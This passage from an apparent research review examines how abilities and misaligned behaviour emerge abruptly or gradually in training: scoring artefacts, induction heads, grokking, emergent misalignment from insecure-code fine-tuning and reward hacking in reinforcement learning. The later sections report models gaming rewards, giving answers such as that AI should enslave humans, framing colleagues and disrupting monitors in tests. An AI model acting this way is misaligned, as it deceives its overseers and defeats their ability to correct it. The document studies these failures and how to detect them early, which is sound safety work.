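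Changing the training levels can also prevent the failure. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents learned to find the coin anywhere after training with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level. Adding more levels with the coin at the far right would not have had this effect, because an agent that always goes right already succeeds on them.

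However, a little variety is not always enough. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues first kept the cheese in the upper right corner, then placed it at random within a growing region around that corner. The agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese.

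## How gradual learning can produce a sudden change in behaviour

When a test score jumps, the network may have changed abruptly or improved steadily for a long time. A jump can come from how researchers score the test, from parts of the network that are useful only together, or from competition between two solutions. Averages can also hide abrupt changes, so a smooth curve doesn't prove that learning was gradual.

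### Tests that give no partial credit

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a set of arithmetic problems, versions of the language model GPT-3 scored close to zero over a wide range of sizes, then did much better at 13 billion parameters. LaMDA, another family of models, made a similar jump at 68 billion. Such jumps were hard to predict. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing on a test of word meaning. Its developers suggested that its architecture might be the reason and proposed changes, but PaLM, a later model, beat guessing at 540 billion parameters without those changes. If dangerous abilities appear in the same way, tests on small models give little warning about large ones.

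Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose an answer has L tokens, a model gets each one right with probability p, and its errors are independent. The chance of a perfect answer is then

accuracy ≈ pᴸ = exp(−L × loss),

where the loss is the average per token. The table shows the result for an answer of ten tokens.

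| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

A researcher who counted wrong tokens would see improvement from each model in the table to the next. With 100 test questions, a researcher who accepted only perfect answers would probably score the first model zero and might conclude that it couldn't do the task at all.

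Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on four GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped with model size when the answers were four or five digits long. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens one would have to change, add or delete to correct them, performance improved smoothly with size. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model was more accurate than chance.

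They then looked at claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92% of the claims relied on one of two scores. Exact match gives credit only for a perfect answer, and the multiple-choice score gives full credit if the right option has the highest probability. When the researchers rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which measures how far the probabilities are from the truth, the jumps in performance disappeared. They also created jumps by changing the scoring. An image network's accuracy on single handwritten digits rose smoothly with size, but its score rose abruptly when they gave credit only for classifying a whole group of digits correctly.

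Wei and colleagues had already raised this possibility. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they thought a lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appear on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get exactly right. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple choice has a threshold too. With four options, a model that raises the probability of the right one from 24% to 28%, and splits the rest equally, goes from no credit to full credit. Wei and colleagues are still right that a developer can't predict from a smooth loss alone at what model size the score will jump. The developer also needs to know how the loss translates into the score.

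Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that the reported emergent abilities might be artefacts, not that language models can't have them. Later work has found abrupt changes that a different score doesn't remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) evaluated training checkpoints on two multiple-choice tests, using accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. All three improved markedly only after the training loss had fallen below a certain level. Scoring can't explain this threshold, but the improvement that begins there can still be gradual.

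*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained on addition with different random seeds and tested them on numbers of a new length. The score was the loss on each answer's worst token, which is continuous, but the models still fell into two groups, with few in between. In such cases, a developer who trains one model of each size might see a jump between two sizes that is partly due to the random seeds.

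Another objection to the mirage claim comes from *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024), which describes a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve without a minimum number of layers and calls this a strong counterargument. The threshold is real, but it applies to model size rather than training time, and nobody has shown how many useful abilities have one. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a model's output, including its vocabulary and word lengths, shifted abruptly at the same point in training.

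The dispute has narrowed since 2023 but hasn't ended. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps in behaviour but not others, and that researchers still can't say in general which jumps reflect a change in a model's internal mechanisms. *From Approximation to Emergence* sensibly suggests trusting a claim of emergence more if it holds when the metric, prompt and subset of the data are changed, and if someone has found the mechanism.

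### When the threshold is also where the harm begins

A sudden jump in performance can matter even if it results from how a test is scored. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, evaluated Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. The score on such a test can be the average number of steps a model completes or how often it completes all 32. The table shows how these two scores would be related if every step were equally hard and an attempt ended at the first failure. The figures are calculations, not the Institute's results.

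| Chance of completing each step | Average steps completed | Attempts that complete all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 8.7 | 3.4% |
| 0.95 | 15.3 | 19% |
| 0.98 | 23.3 | 52% |
| 0.99 | 27.2 | 72% |

As the chance of success at each step rises from 0.9 to 0.98, the average number of steps completed rises less than threefold, while full completions become 15 times as common. Nothing inside the model needs to change abruptly. The rate of full completions reflects the harm more closely, because a network's owner may suffer little damage from an attack that stalls halfway but lose control of everything in one that finishes. The average number of steps is more useful as a warning because it starts to rise earlier.

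Attackers can also try more than once. With a 0.9 chance of success at each step, a single attempt succeeds 3.4% of the time, but ten independent attempts have about a 30% chance of succeeding at least once. So a low completion rate is not much reassurance if attackers can easily retry.

Real steps are not equally hard, which can make the average number of completed steps a worse measure of progress. If a model reliably completes 20 steps and always fails the next one, the average will stay at 20 even while the model improves at everything else. Once the model can complete that step, both scores may jump together. An evaluator could reduce this problem by also starting the model after the step it fails and testing the later steps separately.

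### Parts that are useful only together

The best-known abrupt change inside language models is the formation of induction heads. An attention head is a part of a transformer that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. Induction heads let a model continue a pattern it has already seen in the same text. If a story mentions "Harry Plimpton" and "Harry" comes up again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Plimpton" next, even if the name never appeared in training.

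*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains that a model needs two attention heads in different layers to predict that a second "Harry" will be followed by "Plimpton", as the first was. The first head attaches to each token a record of the token before it, so "Plimpton" carries the information that it followed "Harry". When the model reaches the second "Harry", the other head looks for a token recorded as following "Harry", finds "Plimpton" and raises its probability. Neither head helps with this task on its own, because the second searches for the records that the first creates.

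A simple model shows why such a pair can develop quickly after a long delay. Suppose the benefit is the product of the two heads' strengths. When each head is at 10% of full strength, the benefit is 1% of its maximum. At 50% strength it is 25%, and at 90% it is 81%. The training signal to each head is also proportional to the other's strength, so both grow slowly at first, like two small weights near a saddle.

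Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training. They measured how much each model benefited from context by subtracting its loss on the 50th token of a text from its loss on the 500th. In every model with more than one layer, this score improved sharply early in training, and induction heads formed at the same time. Barez and colleagues place the change between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. The overall loss showed only a small bump.

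Several experiments suggest that induction heads cause the improvement. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could combine each token with the one before it, which removes the need for the first head. One-layer models then showed the improvement, which they otherwise never did, and deeper models showed it earlier. Disabling induction heads in small trained models also greatly reduced their use of context. The evidence for large models is mostly correlational, and Olsson and colleagues describe it as a hypothesis that induction heads account for most learning from context.

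*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a simpler stage before the jump. In its experiments, transformers had to label an item using two labelled examples in the input. At first they chose at random between the two examples' labels, ignoring the other possible labels. Then the loss dropped suddenly to nearly zero as the induction circuit formed. The early behaviour gave the right answer half the time, but it offered little indication of when the next stage would begin.

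Barez and colleagues report that in controlled settings many attention heads develop induction-like behaviour gradually, and that their effects largely add up to the sharp change in performance. The complete circuit can therefore appear in a short window even if no single head changes suddenly.

In one study of grammar learning, the internal structure formed before the behaviour changed. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) studied models that learn by filling in hidden words. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' attention heads began to link grammatically related words during a sharp drop in the loss, and accuracy on a grammar test improved only afterwards. When Chen and colleagues suppressed this attention structure, the grammatical ability appeared later than it otherwise did. Biderman and colleagues point out that changing the timing in this way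 is stronger evidence of causation than observing that one event came before the other.

The delay between structure and ability could give a developer some warning. Barez and colleagues cite a similar 2025 result from Zucchet and colleagues, who found that circuits for recalling facts formed while performance was still on a plateau. In both cases the structure was visible inside the model before performance improved on the relevant test, but in the grammar case the structure itself appeared abruptly.

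### Memorising first and generalising later

Sometimes a network has a solution that works on the training data and gradually builds a better one beside it. This can lead to grokking, which Power and colleagues described in 2022. They trained networks on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a 12-hour clock, so 9 + 5 = 2. The networks soon answered every training problem correctly but did little better than chance on new ones. After many more training steps, accuracy on new problems rose sharply.

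Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 how such a network does modular addition. The final network represents each number with sines and cosines and combines them using trigonometric identities. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is an angle of 270° and 5 an angle of 150°. Their sum, 420°, is one full turn plus 60°, which is 2 o'clock. Unlike a memorised table of answers, this method also works for pairs the network has never seen.

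Once Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they could measure how much of it was present at earlier checkpoints. They called such quantities progress measures. According to Barez and colleagues, the circuit for the general method grew gradually throughout the plateau, while the network still relied on memorised answers. Test accuracy rose once the general circuit was complete and training removed the memorised answers.

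A network's accuracy can jump in this situation because the network picks whichever answer has the highest score. Suppose a new problem has 100 possible answers. The memorised part of the network was never trained on this problem and gives each answer a random score, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The general circuit adds an amount g to the right answer's score. When g is zero, the network is right 1% of the time. As g rises to 1, 2, 3 and 4, accuracy rises to about 8%, 32%, 68% and 91%. Accuracy rises fastest in the middle of this range, although g grows by equal amounts. In real grokking the loss on new problems also drops sharply, so a threshold in the scoring isn't the whole explanation.

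If simplicity means a short description, grokking contradicts the claim that networks learn simple patterns first, because the network learns a long table of answers before a rule that takes one sentence to state. But modular addition isn't simple by every measure. As with parity, knowing only one of the two numbers gives no information about the answer if all pairs are equally common. The network therefore can't learn a useful approximation from one number at a time, and it can reduce the loss sooner by storing answers. By contrast, photographs and ordinary text contain simpler patterns that reduce the loss, which is probably why networks trained on partly noisy photographs learned the shared patterns before they memorised the exceptions.

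The end of training fits the simplicity prior better, because the network finishes with the general rule even though the memorised table also fits the training data. Varma and colleagues (2023) attributed this to weight decay, which favours solutions with small parameters. Suppose memorising needs 0.2 units of squared weight per training example, and the general rule needs 300 units for any number of examples. With 3,000 examples, memorising needs 600 units, so weight decay slowly moves the network towards the rule. Below 1,500 examples, memorising needs less squared weight than the rule. A network that has already learned the rule should therefore lose it if training continues on a small enough dataset. Barez and colleagues report that Varma and colleagues predicted this reversal, called ungrokking, and confirmed it by experiment.

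Grokking is better evidence of how such a jump can happen than of what happens in large language models. Barez and colleagues note that the standard experiments differ from language-model training in dataset size, weight decay and the number of passes through the data. They say nobody has shown that the quantitative results apply to language models. Researchers have also produced or removed grokking by changing the parameters' initial size, so the long delay is not a fixed property of the task.

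### Jumps hidden in an average

The overall loss of a language model usually falls smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues treat such smooth curves as evidence of gradual improvement, but the same curve could be the sum of many jumps. In 2023 Michaud and colleagues proposed the quantisation model, in which networks learn separate units of skill, each of which can appear abruptly. The total loss can still fall smoothly because some skills are useful far more often than others.

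For example, suppose the share of the loss that comes from lacking skill k is proportional to 1/k², and the network learns the skills in order, each in a single step. After ten skills, about 5.8% of the original loss remains, and learning the eleventh removes 0.5% of the original loss. After 100 skills, about 0.6% remains, and learning the next one removes only 0.006%. The later drops are far too small to see on a plot of the total loss, although at each one the network goes from failing at a task to doing it perfectly.

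The quantisation model is a hypothesis about how skills are organised. A smooth fall in total loss doesn't confirm it, because gradual learning would also produce one. To tell which is happening, researchers have to break the total down. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Chang and colleagues that followed one million tokens of held-out text through five training runs. The loss on some tokens rose or fell suddenly. These changes came at consistent points in different runs, which makes random fluctuation an unlikely explanation.

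Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, went further by splitting up the loss on each example. Predicting one token may take several skills learned at different times, so even the loss curve for a single token can be an average. Their method, POLCA, finds directions in parameter space along which the loss curves most. It then estimates how much of the change in an example's loss comes from movement along each direction. To a first approximation, this is the slope of the loss in that direction times the distance moved. If the network moves 0.1 along a direction where the slope is −2, that changes the loss by about −0.2. If it also moves 0.1 along a direction where the slope is 1.5, that adds about 0.15, so the example's loss falls by only about 0.05 in total. POLCA then groups examples whose losses changed at similar times along the same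 direction.

The researchers tested POLCA on a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. One skill in this task is carrying a 1 from the previous column. When they grouped digits by their ordinary loss curves, the groups matched the digit's position in the answer, and the highest share of sums that required carrying in any group was about 51%. With POLCA, the highest share was 97%. In 35.5% of the POLCA groups, the main change began after step 1,000, when the average loss had already levelled off. None of the groups based on ordinary loss curves had its main change that late.

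They also trained a transformer with 40 million parameters on Wikipedia. Using POLCA, they found groups of words with a similar grammatical role, such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. For some of these groups, the loss changed suddenly along one direction while the ordinary loss stayed smooth.

This is good evidence that an average can hide when a network learns a skill, but weaker evidence that most learning is abrupt. The researchers dated each change to the point where a curve accelerated most, and even a gradual curve has such a point. A sudden change along one direction may also have little effect on the network's output if changes along other directions offset it. Both networks had only three layers, so it isn't clear how common such changes are in large models.

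### Who could see a jump coming

Jumps caused by scoring are the easiest to foresee, because the improvement already appears in the model's outputs before the jump. An outside evaluator who can run the model could track wrong tokens or completed steps without access to its parameters. People who see only published pass rates would get no such warning. Partial scores also require someone to divide the task into steps, which is easier for a network attack than for something like deceiving an overseer.

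When an ability depends on several parts, a network's outputs may reveal very little about it until the parts work together. Developers have an advantage over outsiders because they can inspect checkpoints. But researchers found the progress measures for grokking by analysing a network that had already been trained, and Barez and colleagues say that nearly all evidence for early warnings of this kind is retrospective. The first developer to train a network with a new ability would therefore have no measure to use, though someone who later trained a similar network might. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison of training runs with different random seeds, in which abilities generally appeared at similar stages, although some runs differed substantially.

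Developers planning a larger model can get a different kind of warning from smaller ones. In a 2024 study that Barez and colleagues describe, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on a task and found that the ability to do it emerged in less capable models than it would have without fine-tuning. They measured how this shift depended on the amount of fine-tuning data, and used the pattern to predict whether the ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much compute. Developers can use this method only if they know in advance which ability to test and have examples of it.

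The overall loss gives almost no warning of a rare behaviour. Olsson and colleagues mention that reward hacking can emerge in a phase change. If it affected one training example in 10,000, even a complete change in behaviour on those examples might not be visible in the average loss. Testing for reward hacking at every checkpoint would show the change when it happened. To see it earlier, the developer would need a test that gives partial credit or a way to measure the mechanism as it forms.

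## How misaligned behaviour appears during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, more specific dataset. It lets researchers watch misaligned behaviour develop, because the model starts out well behaved and the change takes a few hundred steps or fewer. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which training on harmful examples from one narrow subject makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had an unmentioned security flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a selected set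 of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Models trained on secure code did not behave this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it.

### When the broad behaviour begins

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and tested checkpoints every ten steps to find out when misalignment started. For about 40 steps, models trained on secure and insecure code changed in much the same way on the misalignment questions. After that, the models trained on insecure code gave steadily more probability to misaligned answers, while those trained on secure code levelled off or gave less. They tracked the log-probability of misaligned answers as well as the share of sampled answers that were misaligned, so the gradual rise isn't an artefact of a scoring threshold. However, they report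 averages over several random seeds, which could hide jumps in single runs.

The two groups began to differ in their skill at writing insecure code before step 40, and that skill kept improving afterwards. Betley and colleagues concluded that stopping training early would not be a simple way to get the skill without the misalignment.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reached the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned two copies of each of 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters, one on insecure code and one on secure code. Each run lasted about 40 steps of 128 examples, and they tested roughly eight checkpoints per run. Another language model scored each copy's completions of 240 unfinished sentences from 0 (misaligned) to 10 (fully aligned). They measured emergent misalignment as the gap between the two copies' average scores.

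Two of the 12 models became misaligned with both random seeds, and three more did so with only one. In these seven runs, the model had learned on average 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before misalignment became detectable.

| Model and seed | Final gap (points) | Last checkpoint without detectable misalignment | Task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 100 | 3.06 | Step 8 | 93.3% |
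| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 200 | 4.42 | Step 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, seed 200 | 2.29 | Step 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 100 | 1.02 | Step 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 200 | 1.21 | Step 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, seed 200 | 1.00 | Step 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, seed 200 | 2.06 | Step 28 | 87.2% |

"Detectable" here means statistically significant, which can make a gradual change look delayed. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, then with 720 completions from each copy, the gap must reach about 0.3 points to be significant. A gap that grew steadily to 1.2 points by step 40 would reach 0.3 points at around step 10, so the second Qwen3-235B run may have had no real delay.

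The delay in DeepSeek-V3.1 is harder to explain away. If the gap had grown steadily to 3 or 4 points, it would have become significant by about step 4. In the run that Schreiber and Goldstein plot, it stayed near zero until step 8 and then widened quickly. This is probably the best evidence from fine-tuning of a late and fairly abrupt onset. But the model had seen only about 1,000 examples by step 8, and there are too few checkpoints to tell whether the change took one step or five.

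The disagreement over early stopping seems to come mostly from differences between the tasks. In the runs by Betley and colleagues, the models were still improving at the coding task when misalignment began, so stopping then would have reduced their performance. Most of Schreiber and Goldstein's models had nearly finished learning their task when misalignment began.

The training data also matter. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, on average after learning 38.6% of the task. No checkpoint had learned at least 90% of the task and still had normal alignment. The alignment test measures something much closer to reckless medical advice than to insecure code, so part of this early "misalignment" is probably just the behaviour the models were trained to produce.

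Different kinds of bad behaviour can also begin at different times in the same run. In the DeepSeek-V3.1-Base run in the table, scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, began falling at about step 3, when the model had learned 5.9% of the task. Broader misalignment wasn't detectable until after step 36. A developer who tracked only the broader score would have missed most of the change.

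Lukas Arnold and Johannes Lörch (2025) split the overall change in a model's behaviour into parts. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Arnold and Lörch found that alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total shift and deteriorated last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. A measure of the overall change in a model's answers would therefore mostly pick up style, and a sharp transition in it may have little to do with alignment.

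In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared misalignment with the training loss instead of the step count. In most of their experiments, misalignment rose as the loss fell, roughly following the logarithm of the loss. They then tried to break this link by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. They looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower loss and better alignment. On 320 questions, the largest alignment advantage in such a pair was about 1.5 points out of 100. On only 24 questions, it was 16 points, which was probably noise.

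This result suggests that the schedule affects when a model becomes misaligned mainly by changing how fast it learns the training data. If so, misalignment should rise faster when the loss falls faster. But the experiment covered only one model and one dataset, and the different schedules may have led to the same kind of solution.

### Following a single direction

Most of these experiments used LoRA, a method that leaves the model's original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. In the smallest version, a rank-1 adapter, the addition to a weight matrix is built from two lists of numbers, a and b. For an input x, the adapter multiplies b by the number a·x and adds the result to the matrix's output. The adapter can change the output only along the direction b, so researchers can track how that direction changes during training.

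*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo et al., 2025) used this setup and reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong et al., 2026) explains how to measure the rotation. At each step, one subtracts the adapter's current position from its positions five steps earlier and five steps later, then calculates the cosine of the angle between the two differences. The cosine is −1 if the adapter is moving in a straight line, about −0.71 if it turns 45 degrees, 0 if it turns at a right angle, and 1 if it reverses completely. A short spike therefore means the adapter changed course within about ten steps.

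A change in the direction of the vector b may not change the model's behaviour immediately, because the adapter has little effect on the answers while b is short. Researchers can multiply the adapter by a constant to see what the same direction would do at greater strength, but a sudden change in the amplified model's behaviour doesn't mean that users of the ordinary model would have noticed one.

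Rao and colleagues repeated the rank-1 experiment with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and risky financial advice. They trained the model on bad advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. In the first phase, the cosine spiked near step 200, after about 1,600 examples. The spike did not match the rise in misalignment or recur in the later phases. The adapter's direction swung back and forth throughout training, whether the model was getting better or worse.

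Their comparison is indirect, because it sets the spike from the rank-1 adapter against misalignment rates from a larger, rank-32 adapter. It doesn't refute the transition that Turner and colleagues reported in their own models. But it shows that rotation is an unreliable warning sign, because a developer relying on it would have had one false alarm and missed several changes.

Rao and colleagues also found that an apparently abrupt recovery depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data. At first, 40 examples of good advice were enough to realign the model, and further bad advice no longer had much effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again.

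### Why models learn the broad version

If every training example gives bad financial advice, a model could fit the data equally well by learning to give bad advice only about money or about everything. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues obtained the narrow version by adding a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects. Zhang and colleagues cite that paper's finding that the broad version is much easier to reach, judged by efficiency and stability. A solution is efficient if a small change to the weights lowers the loss a lot, and stable if slightly disturbing the weights does little to degrade it.

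Efficiency matters because gradient descent moves furthest in the directions that lower the loss fastest. Suppose a unit of weight reduces the error by 2 along the broad direction and by 1 along the narrow one. To remove an error of 4, the broad solution needs a weight of 2 and the narrow one a weight of 4. The gradient along the broad direction is also twice as large at the start. If training includes weight decay, the penalty is proportional to the squared weight, which is 4 for the broad solution and 16 for the narrow one.

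This resembles how a shortcut blocks a more complex rule. "Give bad advice" is a shorter instruction than "give bad advice, but only about money". Under Kasetty and colleagues' description-length account, more examples about money would therefore never favour the longer rule.

However, "give bad advice" is a simple pattern only for a model that already has some internal representation of bad advice, which a randomly initialised network lacks. What counts as simple in fine-tuning therefore depends on what the model learned in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text.

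In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found direct evidence of such a representation in GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, on GPT-4o's activity as the model processed pretraining text. They then looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. The most influential one corresponded to a "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models made such answers less common.

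Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, by rewarding o3-mini, a reasoning model, for incorrect answers. A reward is one number per answer, so it carries far less information than a set of written examples. They therefore suggest that broad misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. Betley and colleagues found that a base model, which has had pretraining but no later training to behave well, also became misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code.

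A rival explanation is that fine-tuning damages the model's safety training and lets older behaviour return. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models which began better aligned deteriorated more, as this explanation predicts, though they warn that such models may just be more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind. The explanation fits poorly with the results for the base model, which had no safety training to lose, and for a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. Training on bad advice made that version about as misaligned as the ordinary one. Zhang and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with their pretrained versions question by question and found an average correlation of only about 0.3 between their scores. If fine-tuning only uncovered the pretrained model's behaviour, the correlation should be much higher.

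Zhang and colleagues favour the explanation that a model extends its new behaviour to questions it represents similarly to the training questions. They measured how fine-tuning shifted the model's internal representation of each question. The shifts on training questions could account for most of the direction of the shifts on unrelated test questions, and did so better when the model had represented the two sets similarly before fine-tuning.

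These explanations overlap. A feature learned in pretraining can make the broad solution efficient, and similar representations can extend it to new questions. The evidence doesn't support a preference for simplicity that works the same way in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible to misalignment (the correlation with size was 0.67), and only models above 200 billion parameters became misaligned with both seeds. But other teams, using different data, have seen the effect in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters, so there is no fixed size at which it begins.

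If a model already has the broad behaviour before fine-tuning, it need not go through simpler stages before showing it. Small networks plateau because some of their units have to grow from almost nothing, whereas fine-tuning may only have to strengthen a feature that already works. This would explain why so few examples are enough to change the model's behaviour. It would also mean that we can't infer much about how much warning fine-tuning would give from how slowly networks trained from scratch learn complicated behaviour.

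### The onset of reward hacking

Reinforcement learning strengthens whichever of a model's own answers score well, including reward hacks that don't do the intended task. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that a high score usually reflects good work early in training, but becomes a less reliable sign of it as optimisation continues.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters on coding problems that the models could pass by exploiting one of two loopholes. Across 325 training runs, they recorded the onset of hacking, defined as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploited a loophole. Some models that hacked more often before training took much longer to reach this point than models that had hacked less often. The onset also changed with the learning rate,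 the order of the problems and the number of answers sampled per problem, and it varied between repeats of the same run.

A simple calculation shows why the starting rate isn't enough. Suppose each training step multiplies the odds of hacking by a fixed factor.

| Hacking rate at the start | Growth in odds per step | Step at 10% hacking | Step at 50% | Step at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 49 | 94 | 139 |
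| 0.1% | 5% | 97 | 142 | 187 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 49 | 72 | 96 |

The last-row model starts at a tenth of the first-row model's hacking rate but reaches onset 22 steps earlier. A tenfold lower starting rate adds a fixed number of steps before onset, while doubling the growth rate halves the total number of steps.

The calculation also shows that a single onset step can hide a gradual change. In the first row, hacking takes 90 steps to go from 10% to 90%, almost as long as the wait before the onset. Someone who counted hacks at every step would have plenty of warning, but might see only improvement if they looked at the reward alone. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers planted biases in the scoring and compared the biased score with a clean one. The models came to exploit the biases gradually, so the researchers dated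 the onset using 12 combinations of thresholds and reported the range from the earliest to the latest step. The timing varied considerably between biases.

Deng and colleagues built a simulator that learns how quickly hacking grows and spreads between problems. They fitted it to ten runs of the small model and used it to predict eight new training setups for the larger one. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average. An estimate from five real runs of the same setup was off by 23.5%, which shows how much the timing varies by chance. They also used the simulator to choose an order of problems that delayed the onset by 96.6%. These results relied on loopholes that the researchers knew about and could detect. A developer facing an unknown hack would have no earlier runs to estimate its growth rate from.

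Hacking doesn't always grow steadily. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes models that start to hack, switch to solving problems honestly, and later return to hacking. They returned to it sooner when honest solutions earned less reward. When the problems were easier, Phi-4-mini-instruct, a small model from Microsoft, kept solving them honestly, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct still went back to hacking. When the researchers limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, the honest phase became shorter for both models. A developer who saw hacking fall to a low level and stopped testing for it would have missed the second rise.

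### From hacking to wider misalignment

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model that learns to hack also becomes misaligned in other ways. They gave models information about possible hacks, either in the instructions or through invented documents added to earlier training, then trained them on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that were open to those hacks. Models that learned to hack also behaved badly in unrelated tests, and their misalignment scores rose sharply at about the point when they learned to hack. When the instructions presented hacking as acceptable, the models still hacked but showed much less misalignment in other ways. This fits the earlier finding that training on insecure code does not cause broad misalignment if the user asked for that code.

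Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on Anthropic's models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) attempted a version with open models at the UK AI Security Institute and reported it in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used two Olmo models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion.

When the instructions described the hacks and told the models not to use them, all four models learned to hack in most runs. Misalignment beyond the hacking was modest, averaging between 4% and 6.4% over six tests in the most misaligned of these runs. Most of it came from two tests, one in which a model could frame a colleague and one in which it could disrupt a monitoring system.

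When the models learned about the hacks only from invented documents, the two Olmo models hacked and the GPT-OSS models did not. The most misaligned run with the smaller Olmo model averaged 12.8% misalignment across the tests, with 65% on the test about framing a colleague. Hacking can't account for all of that misalignment, because a comparison model that had the same training with the hacks disabled also became more misaligned. The larger Olmo model had a lower average, about 6%, but a clearer increase over its comparison model.

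Anthropic reported that the documents alone did not raise the misalignment score. In the replication by Golechha and colleagues, the documents did raise it for the larger Olmo model and the larger GPT-OSS model before any reinforcement learning, so some of the misalignment in those models came before the hacking. The replication used undiluted documents, while Anthropic also tried mixing them with ordinary text, which might explain part of the difference.

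The effect of changed instructions was also less clear. Golechha and colleagues trained the smaller Olmo model with six versions of the instructions. It learned to hack under all of them, soonest when told to hack and latest when told not to. But models whose instructions allowed hacking showed the highest misalignment on the two main tests, the reverse of what Anthropic's result would suggest. These runs included a penalty for drifting from the original model. The researchers later found that this penalty tends to reduce misalignment, so there may have been little misalignment to compare between versions.

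The replication provides better evidence of how large the misalignment was than of how quickly it appeared. Golechha and colleagues tested every checkpoint for only one run. For the others, they picked a checkpoint soon after hacking peaked, so they couldn't tell whether misalignment rose along with hacking or after it. In some long runs, the reward collapsed almost to zero and the model then learned to hack again, more firmly than before.

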